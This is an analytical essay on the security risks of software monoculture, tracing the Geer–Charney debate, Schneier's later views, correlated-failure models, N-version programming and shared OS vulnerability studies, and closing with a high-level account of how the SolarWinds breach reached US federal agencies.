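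I think the airline comparison fails for a reason Geer did not give. When regulators ground one type of aircraft, an airline that flies only that type loses its business for a while. Passengers can still book with airlines that fly other types, because air travel as a whole is not a monoculture, even if some airlines are.

Computing could work in the same way, with each organization running one system and different organizations running different ones. Several readers made this point in comments on Schneier's 2010 essay, one of whom noted that a single farmer grows only one or two varieties of potato. Most of the costs Aucsmith listed arise when one organization runs two systems, so this arrangement would avoid them. A government would still pay more when agencies exchange files, share applications or move staff.

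### Charney's case against a second system

Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist and a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, debated Geer at the USENIX technical conference in Boston on June 30, 2004. He argued mainly that Geer's remedy would not work, and spent little time denying that a monoculture could be dangerous.

Charney began with attacks that have little to do with worms. Spies who want to read secret files and people who want to falsify records try to stay unnoticed for as long as possible. He described a case in which a 75-cent accounting error led investigators to a Soviet espionage ring. According to cdevers, he said that monoculture was not really the problem in such cases and that ending it would not make them go away. Geer thought the flood of amateur attacks on Windows gave spies somewhere to hide, so he would not have accepted that monoculture and spying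 were unrelated.

Charney said that worm writers faced with an even split between Windows and Linux would attack both, with one program or with two at once. Attacking only one might be enough. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who was in the audience, recounted in CITP's *Monoculture Debate* that Slammer had caused disruption around the world after infecting less than 0.2% of the machines on the Internet. If so few machines can do so much harm, Charney argued, operating systems would have to diversify "not into two but into millions", as Fisher (2004) reported in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*.

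A reader of Felten's account extended this argument to a market split evenly among three operating systems. If a worm that captures any one of them can flood the whole Internet, attackers have three chances to find a suitable flaw instead of one. Felten agreed that a modest amount of diversity might make floods of traffic more likely, but said it would probably help against attacks that wipe hard disks.

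An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. In it, each operating system has a 10% chance each year of being hit by a worm that infects every machine running it, and these chances are independent.

| | One system everywhere | Two systems, half the machines each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one outbreak | 10% | 19% |
| Chance that every machine is infected | 10% | 1% |
| Average share of machines infected | 10% | 10% |

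If any outbreak would bring down the network, adding the second system nearly doubles the risk of an outage. If a worm wipes the machines it infects but leaves the network working, the average loss stays the same, and the chance of losing every machine falls by 90%. A government that needs some of its computers to survive would much prefer to run both systems.

The 1% figure assumes that the two systems fail independently, and Charney's cross-platform attack calls that assumption into question. Different products can also contain the same code. Lipner and Schmidt noted that Unix and Linux systems from apparently independent suppliers shared components such as BIND and sendmail, along with their flaws, and that many customers might not know this.

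Charney also argued, much like Ranum, that there was already more diversity than most people thought, even within Windows. It is hard to see how he could treat that diversity as a reason not to worry while using Slammer to show that variety achieves little. If 0.2% of machines can disrupt the Internet, then the diversity that protected the other 99.8% did not prevent the disruption.

Geer had anticipated part of this argument. In his opening speech he called Slammer a nuisance and said that a slow infection without symptoms was more frightening, because nobody would react to it. That makes traffic floods a less important test of diversity. When a Google employee told him that a single attack from Windows machines could swamp the company's Unix servers despite its mix of platforms, Geer suggested limiting the bandwidth that machines can use. That may well have been good advice, but it is a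 different remedy from diversity.

Geer answered the demand for millions of systems by suggesting that computers might use some of their growing power to vary themselves automatically, for example with a different instruction set on every machine. Charney thought what Geer wanted was 50 to 100 years off. Less than two years later, Microsoft announced a modest form of such artificial diversity for Windows.

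Krazit (2004), in *Usenix*, also reported Charney's argument that companies with a single vendor find it easier to install patches and critical updates. Geer replied that some people will always fail to patch, and that their infected machines can cause havoc for everyone else. "I don't care what you get," he said. "I just don't want it." A company that has chosen a different system is safe from infection, though not from the traffic that infected machines send.

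### The audience vote

The moderator, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, asked for a show of hands before and after the debate and had each speaker state his position in one sentence. According to Felten, Geer said that monoculture is a danger to security, and Charney said that the remedy Geer and his allies proposed would do little or nothing to make people more secure.

Before the debate, most of the audience agreed with Geer and only a few people with Charney. Afterwards, fewer hands went up for Geer and more for Charney, but Geer still had a very clear majority. Nobody seems to have published a count, but Krazit estimated that about two thirds of the few hundred people there favored more diversity, and cdevers thought opinion had moved only slightly. Fisher reported that many of them wore shirts with Linux logos, so the audience was hardly neutral.

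Felten thought the shift happened because Charney was a skilled debater and more of the audience already knew Geer's arguments. He raised his hand for both men before and after the debate, because he agreed with Geer that monoculture creates dangers and with Charney that its critics had no compelling remedy.

The two sentences are compatible, so voting for one did not mean rejecting the other. The same is true of the positions as cdevers's notes word them. In those notes, Geer held that diversity promotes health in any ecosystem, and Charney held that forcing diversity does not solve the problem. Geer complained in a comment on Felten's account that the speakers could not cross-examine each other. The official question had been only whether an operating-system monoculture was a threat to security. Geer said Charney had in effect conceded that it was, then changed the subject to whether Geer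 had an alternative.

Felten's own remedy was real competition between software makers. Attackers pay less attention to less common products, which gives customers a reason to choose them, and he suspected that a working market would solve the diversity problem on its own. This would avoid the "forced diversity" that Charney objected to. But the advantage shrinks as a product becomes popular. Gartenberg recalled that viruses had regularly plagued Macintosh users in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit share of the market. Customers also have no reason to consider the harm that their infected machines do to others. To address this, Geer proposed legal liability for vendors and for owners who leave their machines unprotected.

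### Schneier's second thoughts

In *Software Monoculture*, part of a 2010 exchange with Ranum for the magazine *Information Security*, Schneier wrote that the argument he had signed in 2003 "makes sense as far as it goes" but has three basic flaws.

The monoculture argument treats computers as if they were as simple as potatoes. Schneier came to agree with Ranum that machines with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, patches and configurations. His example was the Storm worm, which affected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. The estimate is rough, and even its low end is more than ten times the Slammer worm's measured total.

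It also plays down the cost of diversity. Schneier thought that running half Windows and half Linux would cost less than twice as much as running one of them, because some of the work overlaps. But he believed that one system "locked down by experts" was far more secure than two run by less expert administrators. This went further than his 2006 comment to Naraine that monoculture was less secure but cheaper.

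Finally, Schneier wrote that two operating systems provide little more diversity than one by the standard of South American farmers, who traditionally grew hundreds of varieties of potato. He added that a mixed network may be worse, because its security is mostly that of its weakest part and an attacker can choose which part to attack.

Whether the weakest part decides the outcome depends on what the attacker wants. If every computer in an office can open the same confidential files, an intruder needs only one of them, and a second operating system gives the intruder more flaws to choose from. If the goal is to stop the office from working, the attacker has to disable both systems. A reader of Schneier's essay compared the first situation to early aircraft that needed both their engines to stay in the air. Another reader had seen the opposite, when a faulty antivirus update disabled his organization's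 Windows machines and a few Linux and Mac computers kept it going. Diversity makes a total failure less likely but adds places where something can fail, a trade-off that Rich (2010) had described a few months earlier in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*.

Geer made a similar point in 2006, when he told Naraine that organizations could either embrace monoculture and manage their risks consistently, or avoid it to survive. An agency that mainly has secrets to protect might reasonably choose differently from one that has to keep answering emergency calls.

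Schneier also argued that some monoculture is unavoidable, since computers need common protocols and formats such as TCP/IP and HTML to communicate. Geer had rejected this use of the word "monoculture" in 2004, on the grounds that a protocol is only a set of rules, which many different programs can follow. He saw the danger as nearly everyone using the same program. His example was a set of attacks on equipment that used SNMP, a protocol for managing networks. SNMP relied on a specification so complex that almost everyone used the same compiler, a tool that turns the specification into working code. Schneier accepted that different implementations were a good thing but said they would not protect anyone completely, which leaves little disagreement between him and Geer on this point.

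Schneier, then, mainly gave up the remedy. If two systems are little better than one, a rule that caps each system at 50% achieves very little. He also dropped the assumption that machines with the same software will all fail together. He still believed that a single exploit can affect everyone who has the flaw, and wrote that "monoculture is dangerous and diversity is important". But he now thought it more important to put time and effort into protecting the existing systems.

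In his half of the exchange, Ranum repeated that organizations patch at different rates, and added that some systems are only loosely connected or sit in "walled gardens". According to *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons*, by the security research firm Securosis, he also pointed out that attackers had been breaking into systems every week for 15 years and the Internet still worked. Securosis found most of his points shaky but liked that one, arguing that companies are much better at recovering from disasters than at security, so they restore their data, install the patch and carry on.

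The Internet's survival is reassuring about the attacks that actually happened, but most attackers in those years wanted to steal data or use the machines they captured, which requires working machines. A reader of the Securosis article noted that the risks of monoculture might reappear in a war, when an attacker would want to destroy a country's infrastructure. Fifteen years of theft are little evidence of how well thousands of companies would recover if they all had to restore their systems in the same week.

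### Two separate claims

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that a monoculture is dangerous with the claim that there is an affordable way to remove the danger, such as the 50% rule.

Ranum disputed that monoculture was dangerous, while Charney, Felten and, in 2010, Schneier mostly accepted the danger but doubted that diversity was the remedy. *No clear answers on monoculture issues* (Whittaker, 2003) took the same view. It said that people obviously need to avoid a situation in which one attack could compromise every machine on the Internet, but that it was "naive" to see monoculture as the main cause and its destruction as the cure. Perry Metzger, who co-wrote the 2003 report, came close to this position while arguing for diversity. From the audience at USENIX, he said that diversity was not a cure-all but helped with certain classes of problem, and he asked Charney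 whether having only Windows machines made anything safer from worms. Charney answered that old, unpatched versions of Windows were bad and that customers should work out where diversity would help them most.

The claims also need different evidence. Worms and undisclosed flaws can show that a monoculture is dangerous, but showing that a second operating system is worth its price requires comparing the cost of a mix with the losses it prevents, and neither side did that. The high cost of a mix is no evidence that a monoculture is safe, so an agency that decides it cannot afford a second system still needs a way to keep working when its only one fails.

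## When a mix of systems limits the damage

The protection a second system gives a government depends mainly on how often both systems fail together. The earlier example of two operating systems assumed independent failures. That assumption is doubtful for real products, so the calculation should include the correlation between their failures.

### A worked example

In an invented example, twenty agencies can choose between two platforms. Each platform has a 10% chance per year, p, of a flaw that attackers find and use against every agency on it. The chance that the second platform fails in a year when the first one does is q. If the platforms are independent, q equals p, or 10%. If they share a lot of code, q may be much higher. If q is 100%, they always fail together, and the risk is the same as if all the agencies used one platform.

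Each platform now serves ten agencies. All twenty fall only if both platforms fail in the same year, which has a chance of pq. The chance that at least one agency falls is 2p − pq. This is the sum of the two platforms' chances of failing, minus the chance that both fail, which the sum counts twice.

| | One platform | Two platforms, independent (q = 10%) | Two platforms, q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
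| All twenty agencies fall | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| At least one agency falls | 10% | 19% | 14% |
| Average number that fall per year | 2 | 2 | 2 |

As in the earlier example, the mix leaves the average loss unchanged. It hinders an attacker who must disable everyone but helps one who needs only a single way in. A higher q shrinks both effects, so Schneier's claim that two systems are little better than one is much more accurate for closely related products than for unrelated ones.

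More platforms would strengthen both effects. With four independent platforms of five agencies each, the chance that all twenty agencies are breached is one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one is breached is 34%. Independent platforms are hard to find, however. Bradner (2004) noted that with ten operating systems that shared no code, any one flaw would expose only about 10% of an organization, but he thought it next to impossible to find more than three.

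The example also assumes that p stays at 10% when agencies split between two systems. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, gave two reasons why p might fall: common products are more attractive targets, and infections spread faster among them. If p fell to 7%, the average loss would drop to 1.4 agencies a year. But if overstretched staff ran both systems badly and p rose to 13%, the average would be 2.6.

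### Links between agencies

So far we have assumed that a flaw harms only the agencies whose platform has it. But agencies also exchange files and accept each other's log-ins, and an attacker who controls one agency can use these links to reach others. Let t be the chance that an attacker who has broken only one platform uses these links to get into the agencies on the other. The chance that the attacker gets into all twenty agencies is then pq + t(2p − 2pq).

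With independent platforms, this chance is 1% if there are no usable links and 4.6% if t is 20%. At t = 50% it reaches 10%, the same as with a single platform, and the average loss has risen from 2 agencies to 2.9. The break-even point is t = 50% for any q below 100%. Above that, the mix is worse than a single platform even against an attacker who must disable every agency.

The arrangement of the systems matters too. Suppose twenty agencies are connected in a row, ten on each of two platforms, and a worm that infects only one platform can spread only between neighbors. If the platforms alternate, the worm stops at the first agency it infects, but if each platform has its own half of the row, it can infect ten. In *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks*, Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2020) used this idea to measure diversity. They judged a machine by the software flaws on nearby machines along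 the paths an attacker could take to it.

Any fixed limit on market share is doubtful. In *The Evolution of Security* (ACM Queue, 2007), Geer cited simulations at George Mason University in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike. Such a threshold probably depends on how the simulated network connects its machines, so it may not suit a government whose agencies have stronger or weaker links.

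### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system accepts the majority's answer. Engineers usually estimated the reliability of such systems by assuming that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

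Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

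Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Two of those inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

The value of q varied widely from pair to pair. Version 20 failed on fewer than 0.1% of all inputs, but it failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed, so q for that pair was 100%. When version 6 failed, version 22 failed only 1.3% of the time, close to its overall failure rate of 1%. Many other pairs never failed together. Location did not explain the overlaps, since versions 8 and 20 came from different universities.

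Some of the mistakes came from the problem itself. Each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. The student with the most experience in this type of programming made several of the same mistakes as others.

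Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misstating what it had involved. The original paper was fairly cautious. It covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

The published counts show that a second program helped a great deal, though far less than the theory predicted. On average, a single program among the 27 failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while two programs picked at random both failed on only about 13. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

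Those 13 inputs matter more for security than for reliability. A random fault will rarely hit one of them, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. Testing cannot easily rule out such inputs. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost never fail.

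### Flaws shared between operating systems

Public records of flaws in operating systems give a rough idea of q. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) studied 11 systems using reports from 1994 to September 2010 in the US National Vulnerability Database. They discarded unclear and disputed entries, read the remaining 1,887 by hand, and counted the flaws shared by each of the 55 pairs of systems.

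They also made a stricter count to represent a server with no unnecessary software, kept in a locked room. This count left out flaws in applications and flaws that an attacker could not use over a network.

| Pair | Flaws in each | Flaws in common | Flaws in common, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 481 and 343 | 253 | 81 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 201 and 369 | 61 | 11 |
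| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 142 and 258 | 53 | 32 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 400 and 369 | 13 | 4 |
| Windows 2000 and Solaris | 481 and 400 | 9 | 3 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 201 and 343 | 0 | 0 |

Windows 2000 had 74% of the flaws in Windows 2003, so a government that split its machines between those two would have gained little. Unrelated systems overlapped far less. On the strict count, more than half of the 55 pairs of systems shared at most one flaw.

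In the worked example, q is a chance per year, so these percentages don't exactly match it. Solaris and Red Hat shared only about 3% of their flaws, but that was 13 flaws in about 15 years, or nearly one a year, and a patient attacker might need only one.

Garcia and colleagues also tested whether past records can guide the choice of systems. They imagined a service that runs on four servers and still works correctly if an attacker controls one. Using the strict count, they chose systems from the records up to 2005 and checked the choice against flaws reported from 2006 to 2010. Four servers running Debian would have faced nine of these later flaws, each of which could have compromised all four. A set of Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD would have faced only one flaw that affected more than one server.

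They suggested a cheaper set of OpenBSD, NetBSD, Debian and Red Hat, which administrators can manage in similar ways. But OpenBSD and NetBSD shared seven flaws in the later period, any of which could have given an attacker control of two of the four servers. The systems that are easiest to manage together may also be the most likely to be vulnerable to the same attack.

One flaw from 2008, in the design of the basic Internet protocol TCP, affected nine of the 11 systems and allowed attackers to disrupt a machine's service. If a protocol's rules are flawed, different programs that follow them can all have the flaw. Geer's 2004 argument that a protocol is only a set of rules, and therefore not a monoculture, is fair for most protocols but doesn't account for such flaws.

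The data have serious limits, which the paper discusses. The database lists flaws, not break-ins, and it is often unclear whether anyone checked every system named in a report. Researchers also look harder at popular products, so a little-used system may appear to share few flaws because few people have examined it. On the other hand, the study combined all releases of each system, which probably overstated the overlap between any two particular releases.

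### Repair time and cost

The average of two failed agencies a year leaves out how long they stay down. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* argued that simultaneous failures take longer to repair, so uniform software raises the expected loss. A mix of systems could then benefit even an organization that cares only about its average loss.

If one repair team restores two agencies a day, the twenty agencies lose 110 working days in total when all of them fail, but only 30 when ten fail. The expected loss is 11 working days a year with a single platform, 6.5 with two independent platforms, and 9 with two platforms if q is 60%.

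This reduction depends on a team that can repair either platform. If half the team knows only one platform and half only the other, each half restores one agency a day and the expected loss rises back to 11. To avoid that, the government has to pay for staff who know both systems well, which Microsoft's security managers had doubted was realistic.

Chen, Kataria and Krishnan built a fuller mathematical model in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management* (2011). It includes attacks that work only on one product, only on the other, or on both. In the model, failures become more correlated as the products share more flaws. One product can also attract more attacks than the other.

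They proved that a mix is better for anyone who dislikes large losses, provided that the two products attract attacks at comparable rates. When the rates differ widely, a mix can raise the average loss. If one platform has a 10% chance of failing each year and the other has a 1% chance, putting all twenty agencies on the safer one gives an average loss of 0.2 agencies a year, while splitting them evenly gives 1.1.

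None of this work puts a figure on the cost of diversity. Garcia and colleagues thought the costs "reasonably easy to assess" and listed software, hardware, more complicated management and applications that need one vendor's features, but gave no amounts. They found the security benefit much harder to predict. Writing separate versions of a program from scratch used to be too expensive for most purposes, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has led people to try the approach again. Whether different AI models make different mistakes is a separate question.

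### Why Birman and Schneider favored a monoculture

In 2007 the US Air Force was requiring all its new desktop computers to run nearly the same software. Experts met that October, at the request of its chief information officer's staff, to discuss the security risks. Two Cornell computer scientists, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, wrote the report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). They advised the Air Force to go ahead, provided it added artificial diversity of the kind Microsoft had announced for Vista.

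Their argument depends on separating three kinds of attack. A configuration attack exploits a mistake in how somebody set up a machine, such as an unchanged default password. A monoculture reduces these attacks because experts can spend a long time getting one standard setup right and then copy it to every machine. If every machine has a different setup, some will almost certainly be wrong.

A technology attack exploits a mistake in the software itself, as the worms of 2001 to 2003 did. A monoculture makes these attacks worse because every machine has the same mistake. Birman and Schneider expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easier configuration mistakes were gone, so they wanted artificial diversity.

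A trust attack uses one machine's access to get into others. The Air Force grouped its machines into "enclaves", whose members trusted each other more than they trusted outsiders. In a mixed enclave, an attacker can break into whichever machine has a usable flaw and use its access to reach the rest, as the attacker in the worked example does in crossing from one platform to the other. The proposed defense was to give each machine and program only the access it needs.

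The case for starting with a monoculture rests on weak evidence about configuration. The participants believed that configuration mistakes were the largest source of vulnerability, but they had no data and suggested that the National Security Agency probably did. The case would be weaker if technology attacks were already more common than configuration attacks. The report also warned that current attacks are a poor guide to future ones, because a foreign government has no reason to use a subtle attack while an obvious one still works.

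*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) repeated the argument for a wider audience and called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense". The compromise is attractive because administrators still have only one system to learn and patch, while an attacker faces many slightly different copies.

### Randomizing memory addresses

Address-space randomization, the form of artificial diversity in Vista, changes where a program's parts sit in memory. It works against attacks that need to know those positions:

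1. A program reserves a small space in memory for incoming data, such as a file name, but fails to check the length.
2. An attacker sends data that is too long. The excess overwrites a nearby number, which tells the processor where in memory to find its next instructions.
3. The attacker replaces that number with the address of code that will do something useful, such as start another program.
4. Without randomization, that code is at the same address on every identical machine, so an attacker who finds the address once can use it everywhere.
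5. With randomization, the operating system places the code at an unpredictable address. The attacker's number now usually points to the wrong place, and the program crashes.

The flaw is still there, and an attack that guesses the right position still works. If the system chooses among 256 equally likely positions, a worm that tries each of a million machines once will get into about 3,900 and crash the program on most of the others. This protection helps a lot if an agency is mainly worried about stolen files, but much less if it has to keep its systems running. Schneider's report stressed that availability is crucial in combat.

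The positions also have to stay secret. The operating system needs a good source of randomness to choose them, and the record a computer saves after a crash may reveal them to an attacker. The protection did not cover programs in interpreted languages, such as scripts on web pages. In 2008 Vista randomized the operating system but not most applications, so the report recommended that the Air Force press its application suppliers for similar protection. Varied copies are also harder to debug, and nobody had a good way to measure how much protection a given amount of variation provides.

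Randomization does not protect against bad configuration or misplaced trust between machines. It also does not stop malicious code in the vendor's own update, because the computer runs that code as a normal part of the program, wherever it sits in memory.

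## How the SolarWinds breach reached federal agencies

In the spring of 2020, up to 18,000 organizations downloaded a software update that SolarWinds had built and signed without knowing that intruders had altered it.

### What Orion could reach

Administrators of large computer networks use Orion to check whether servers and applications are working and to view and change each device's configuration from one place. If a mail server in a regional office fails, Orion can alert headquarters.

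Orion needs accounts on the equipment it monitors. Administrators commonly gave it "pervasive privileges", according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks. An intruder who controls Orion therefore starts with accounts that work on many other machines, whereas one who breaks into an ordinary office computer can at first do only what its user can do. Orion also routinely contacts devices all over the network, so security staff have little reason to be suspicious when it does.

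### The intruders at SolarWinds

It is unclear how the intruders first got into SolarWinds. In May 2021, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* listed three likely routes: an undisclosed flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or a message that tricked an employee. The company ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch. If that is right, prompt patching, which protected federal agencies from the Blaster worm, would not have kept these intruders out.

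The estimated date of entry became earlier as the investigation went on. In January 2021 SolarWinds dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. In May it reported that the intruders had been inside for at least nine months before October 2019, which means since January 2019 or earlier. The Government Accountability Office's main account of the breach, *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), also gives January 2019.

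The intruders spent those months studying the company. They used stolen log-ins, read some employees' email and moved files that SolarWinds believes contained source code, including Orion's. Another file may have held customer data, such as the hardware addresses of registered Orion servers, which would have helped the intruders work out which organizations ran Orion. SolarWinds could not determine what was in these files.

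The intruders did a test run in October 2019. The version of Orion released that month appears to have contained small changes meant only to check that the intruders could insert code into the product. No one publicly reported a problem with Orion until more than a year later.

From February 20, 2020, the intruders inserted a working backdoor, which investigators named Sunburst, by taking advantage of the way companies produce software. Programmers keep the source code they write in a central store called a repository, and a build server turns a copy of it into the program that customers run.

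The intruders put a tool on the build server rather than changing the repository. CrowdStrike, a security company SolarWinds had brought in to investigate, described the tool in *SUNSPOT*. The tool waited for a build of Orion to begin, replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, and restored the original when the build had finished. It also had several safeguards against build failures, which would have led SolarWinds' programmers to investigate.

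Customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June 2020. In June the intruders, still undetected, removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. They no longer needed it there because the backdoor was already on customers' servers.

### Why the signature did not help

SolarWinds signed its updates, as careful software companies do. A digital signature is a number that the company calculates from the finished file with a secret key. The customer's computer checks the signature using the company's public certificate. A successful check shows that somebody with SolarWinds' key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

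Code signing protects customers against an attacker who sets up a fake download site or alters an update on its way to them. But the SolarWinds intruders changed Orion before the company signed it, so the company's own process applied a genuine signature to the altered program. The signature correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds and had not changed since it was signed, but it could not show that the program matched the code SolarWinds' programmers had written.

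Reading the source code in the repository would not have revealed the backdoor, because the repository was clean. A better check is to build the same source code on separate machines and compare the results. SolarWinds announced after the breach that it would do this in three environments, each with its own log-ins, so that an attacker would have to make the same change in all three.

### From Orion to an agency's mail

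CISA and GAO described how the intruders got from an Orion server to an agency's email:

1. The agency installed the update. The backdoor did nothing for about two weeks, so an administrator who tried out the update for a few days would have noticed nothing wrong.
2. The backdoor then collected information about the agency's systems and contacted an internet address that the intruders controlled. It disguised these messages as normal Orion traffic. It also shut down if it appeared to be running on a security analyst's test machine.
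3. The intruders looked at what had come in and decided whether the victim was worth pursuing. If it was, they directed the backdoor to a second address, through which they could give it commands and install more malicious software.
4. They used Orion's privileges and other stolen accounts to move through the network until they had administrators' rights over the system that handles log-ins.
5. With those rights, they obtained the certificate that the agency used to sign login tokens.
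6. They made their own tokens and used them to read mail stored in the cloud.

When an employee logs in, the agency's login system issues a signed token, which is a temporary digital pass. Other services, such as email, file storage, travel booking and timecards, can accept the token without asking for a password again. Anyone with the signing certificate can issue a token in any employee's name. CISA called such tokens "unauthorized but valid". The mail service checked the tokens' signatures and found them genuine, as customers' computers had with the Orion update.

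The intruders also added their own credentials to applications that the agency already used in Microsoft's cloud. This gave them another way to reach mail and files, and it left little evidence. Some Microsoft 365 licenses did not include logs of this kind of access, so agencies with those licenses could not check for it afterwards.

CISA found that the intruders had targeted the email accounts of key staff, including IT and incident response staff. If an agency planned its response by email, the intruders might have read those plans. CISA advised victims to agree on other ways to communicate.

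Once the intruders could issue their own tokens, removing Orion no longer shut them out. Birman and Schneider had warned the Air Force about this kind of trust attack. Intruders could have read an agency's mail even if its desktops ran a mix of operating systems, because the mail service trusted the login system and they could reach the login system through Orion.

### Counting the victims

Published counts of the victims range from nine to 18,000 because they measure different things.

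| Group | Number | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Orion customers that SolarWinds notified | About 33,000 | SolarWinds |
| Customers that could have received an altered update | Nearly 18,000 | SolarWinds, from its download records |
| Customers that the intruders actually exploited through the backdoor | Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds, by estimate |
| Federal agencies compromised | Nine | An official of the National Security Council |

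The first figure comes from Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. If it is right, almost half of Orion's customers never had an altered version, most likely because they did not update that spring.

People often give 18,000 as the number of organizations hacked, and SolarWinds complained about this. Some of the 18,000 customers downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor could not contact the intruders.

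SolarWinds based its estimate of fewer than 100 on a sample of records from the Domain Name System, which computers use to look up internet addresses. The company used these records to gauge how many servers had gone on to communicate with the intruders. It had an interest in a low number because shareholders were suing it over its security.

Other counts are close to SolarWinds' estimate, however. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued in January with the FBI and two intelligence agencies, reported that the intruders had gone on to exploit their access at "a much smaller number" of organizations than 18,000, including fewer than ten federal agencies. The government later counted roughly 100 companies and nine agencies, according to SecurityWeek. This total is slightly higher than SolarWinds' estimate, perhaps because it included victims that the intruders had reached without Orion. Early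 reports of more than 250 victims were probably too high.

The intruders exploited fewer than one in 180 of the customers that could have received the update. This was mostly deliberate. They wanted intelligence, so they picked the organizations most likely to have it, and every extra victim would have increased the risk of discovery. GAO warned that they could have used their access for far more destructive operations.

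GAO counted nine compromised agencies but did not list them. The Treasury and Commerce departments were the first known victims. Reuters reported in December 2020 that hackers had broken into them through the updates, as Stubbs and Satter recounted the next day. At Commerce, the hackers breached the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, according to SC Media's *Disconnect or power down*. In July 2021, according to ChannelE2E's timeline of the breach, the Justice Department disclosed that the intruders had gained access to employees' email accounts in 27 US Attorneys' offices, which prosecute federal crimes around the country. Justice counts as one of the nine agencies, regardless of how many of its offices were affected.

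Federal rules require an agency to tell Congress about a "major incident", such as one likely to harm national security. Only five of the 24 largest agencies reported the SolarWinds breach as one. Two others told GAO that nobody had compromised their information or successfully exploited their systems, and another concluded that what had happened to it did not meet the definition. The remaining 16 gave no explanation.

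### Entry without Orion

Some victims of the same campaign did not use Orion, and others had it but showed no sign that anyone had exploited it. CISA found that in some of these cases the intruders had guessed passwords or used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. In other cases they used poorly secured administrator log-ins that worked over the internet.

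The security company Volexity reported a more elaborate method used by intruders it linked to the same campaign. They stole a secret key from a victim's mail system and used it to get past the second login step, which normally asks for something besides a password.

This weakens any argument that the government could have avoided the break-ins just by using several network-management products. An agency without Orion would have escaped the altered update, but the intruders might still have targeted it, and a weak password might have been enough to let them in. CISA didn't publish how many victims the intruders reached in each way. Orion was probably useful to them mainly because one operation at SolarWinds gave them a choice of thousands of networks, whereas password attacks have to succeed against each victim separately.

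### Discovery and the emergency directive

FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins for other organizations, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020. It was the first to notice the campaign, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) reported that SolarWinds learned of the backdoor on December 12. By then the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for almost two years and in some customers' networks for up to nine months.

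Several agencies also learned from Microsoft that intruders had breached their unclassified systems, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). Microsoft and other companies then took control of the internet address that the backdoor contacted first. By December 15, the backdoor could no longer connect new victims to the intruders. The takeover did not help organizations where the intruders had already switched to other addresses.

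On the evening of Sunday, December 13, CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off the suspect versions of Orion immediately and to confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. It was only the fifth such order CISA had issued under powers Congress gave it in 2015.

The order required agencies with the necessary skills to preserve evidence by copying the Orion server's memory before disconnecting the server. They also had to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised and replace every password that Orion had used or stored. At a large department, that could mean rebuilding much of the network. The order did not bind the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which run their own systems.

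CISA said disconnecting Orion was the only known remedy at the time. But many agencies used Orion to monitor their networks, so they had to turn it off just when they needed to look for intruders. Agencies with another way to see their network traffic were in a much better position that week.

By January 2021 the National Security Agency had examined a new version of Orion and confirmed that it did not contain the backdoor. CISA allowed agencies to use it under certain conditions but warned that some risk remained. The intruders had spent a long time in the build process and probably knew Orion's code well, so they were in a strong position to find other undisclosed flaws in it. Geer had made much the same argument in 2004 about people who had read the leaked Windows source code.

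The January joint statement described the attackers as "likely Russian in origin" and the operation as intelligence gathering. On April 15, 2021, the government formally attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, and announced sanctions. Russia had denied involvement in December 2020. The agencies published many of the intruders' techniques, but the attribution probably also relied on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

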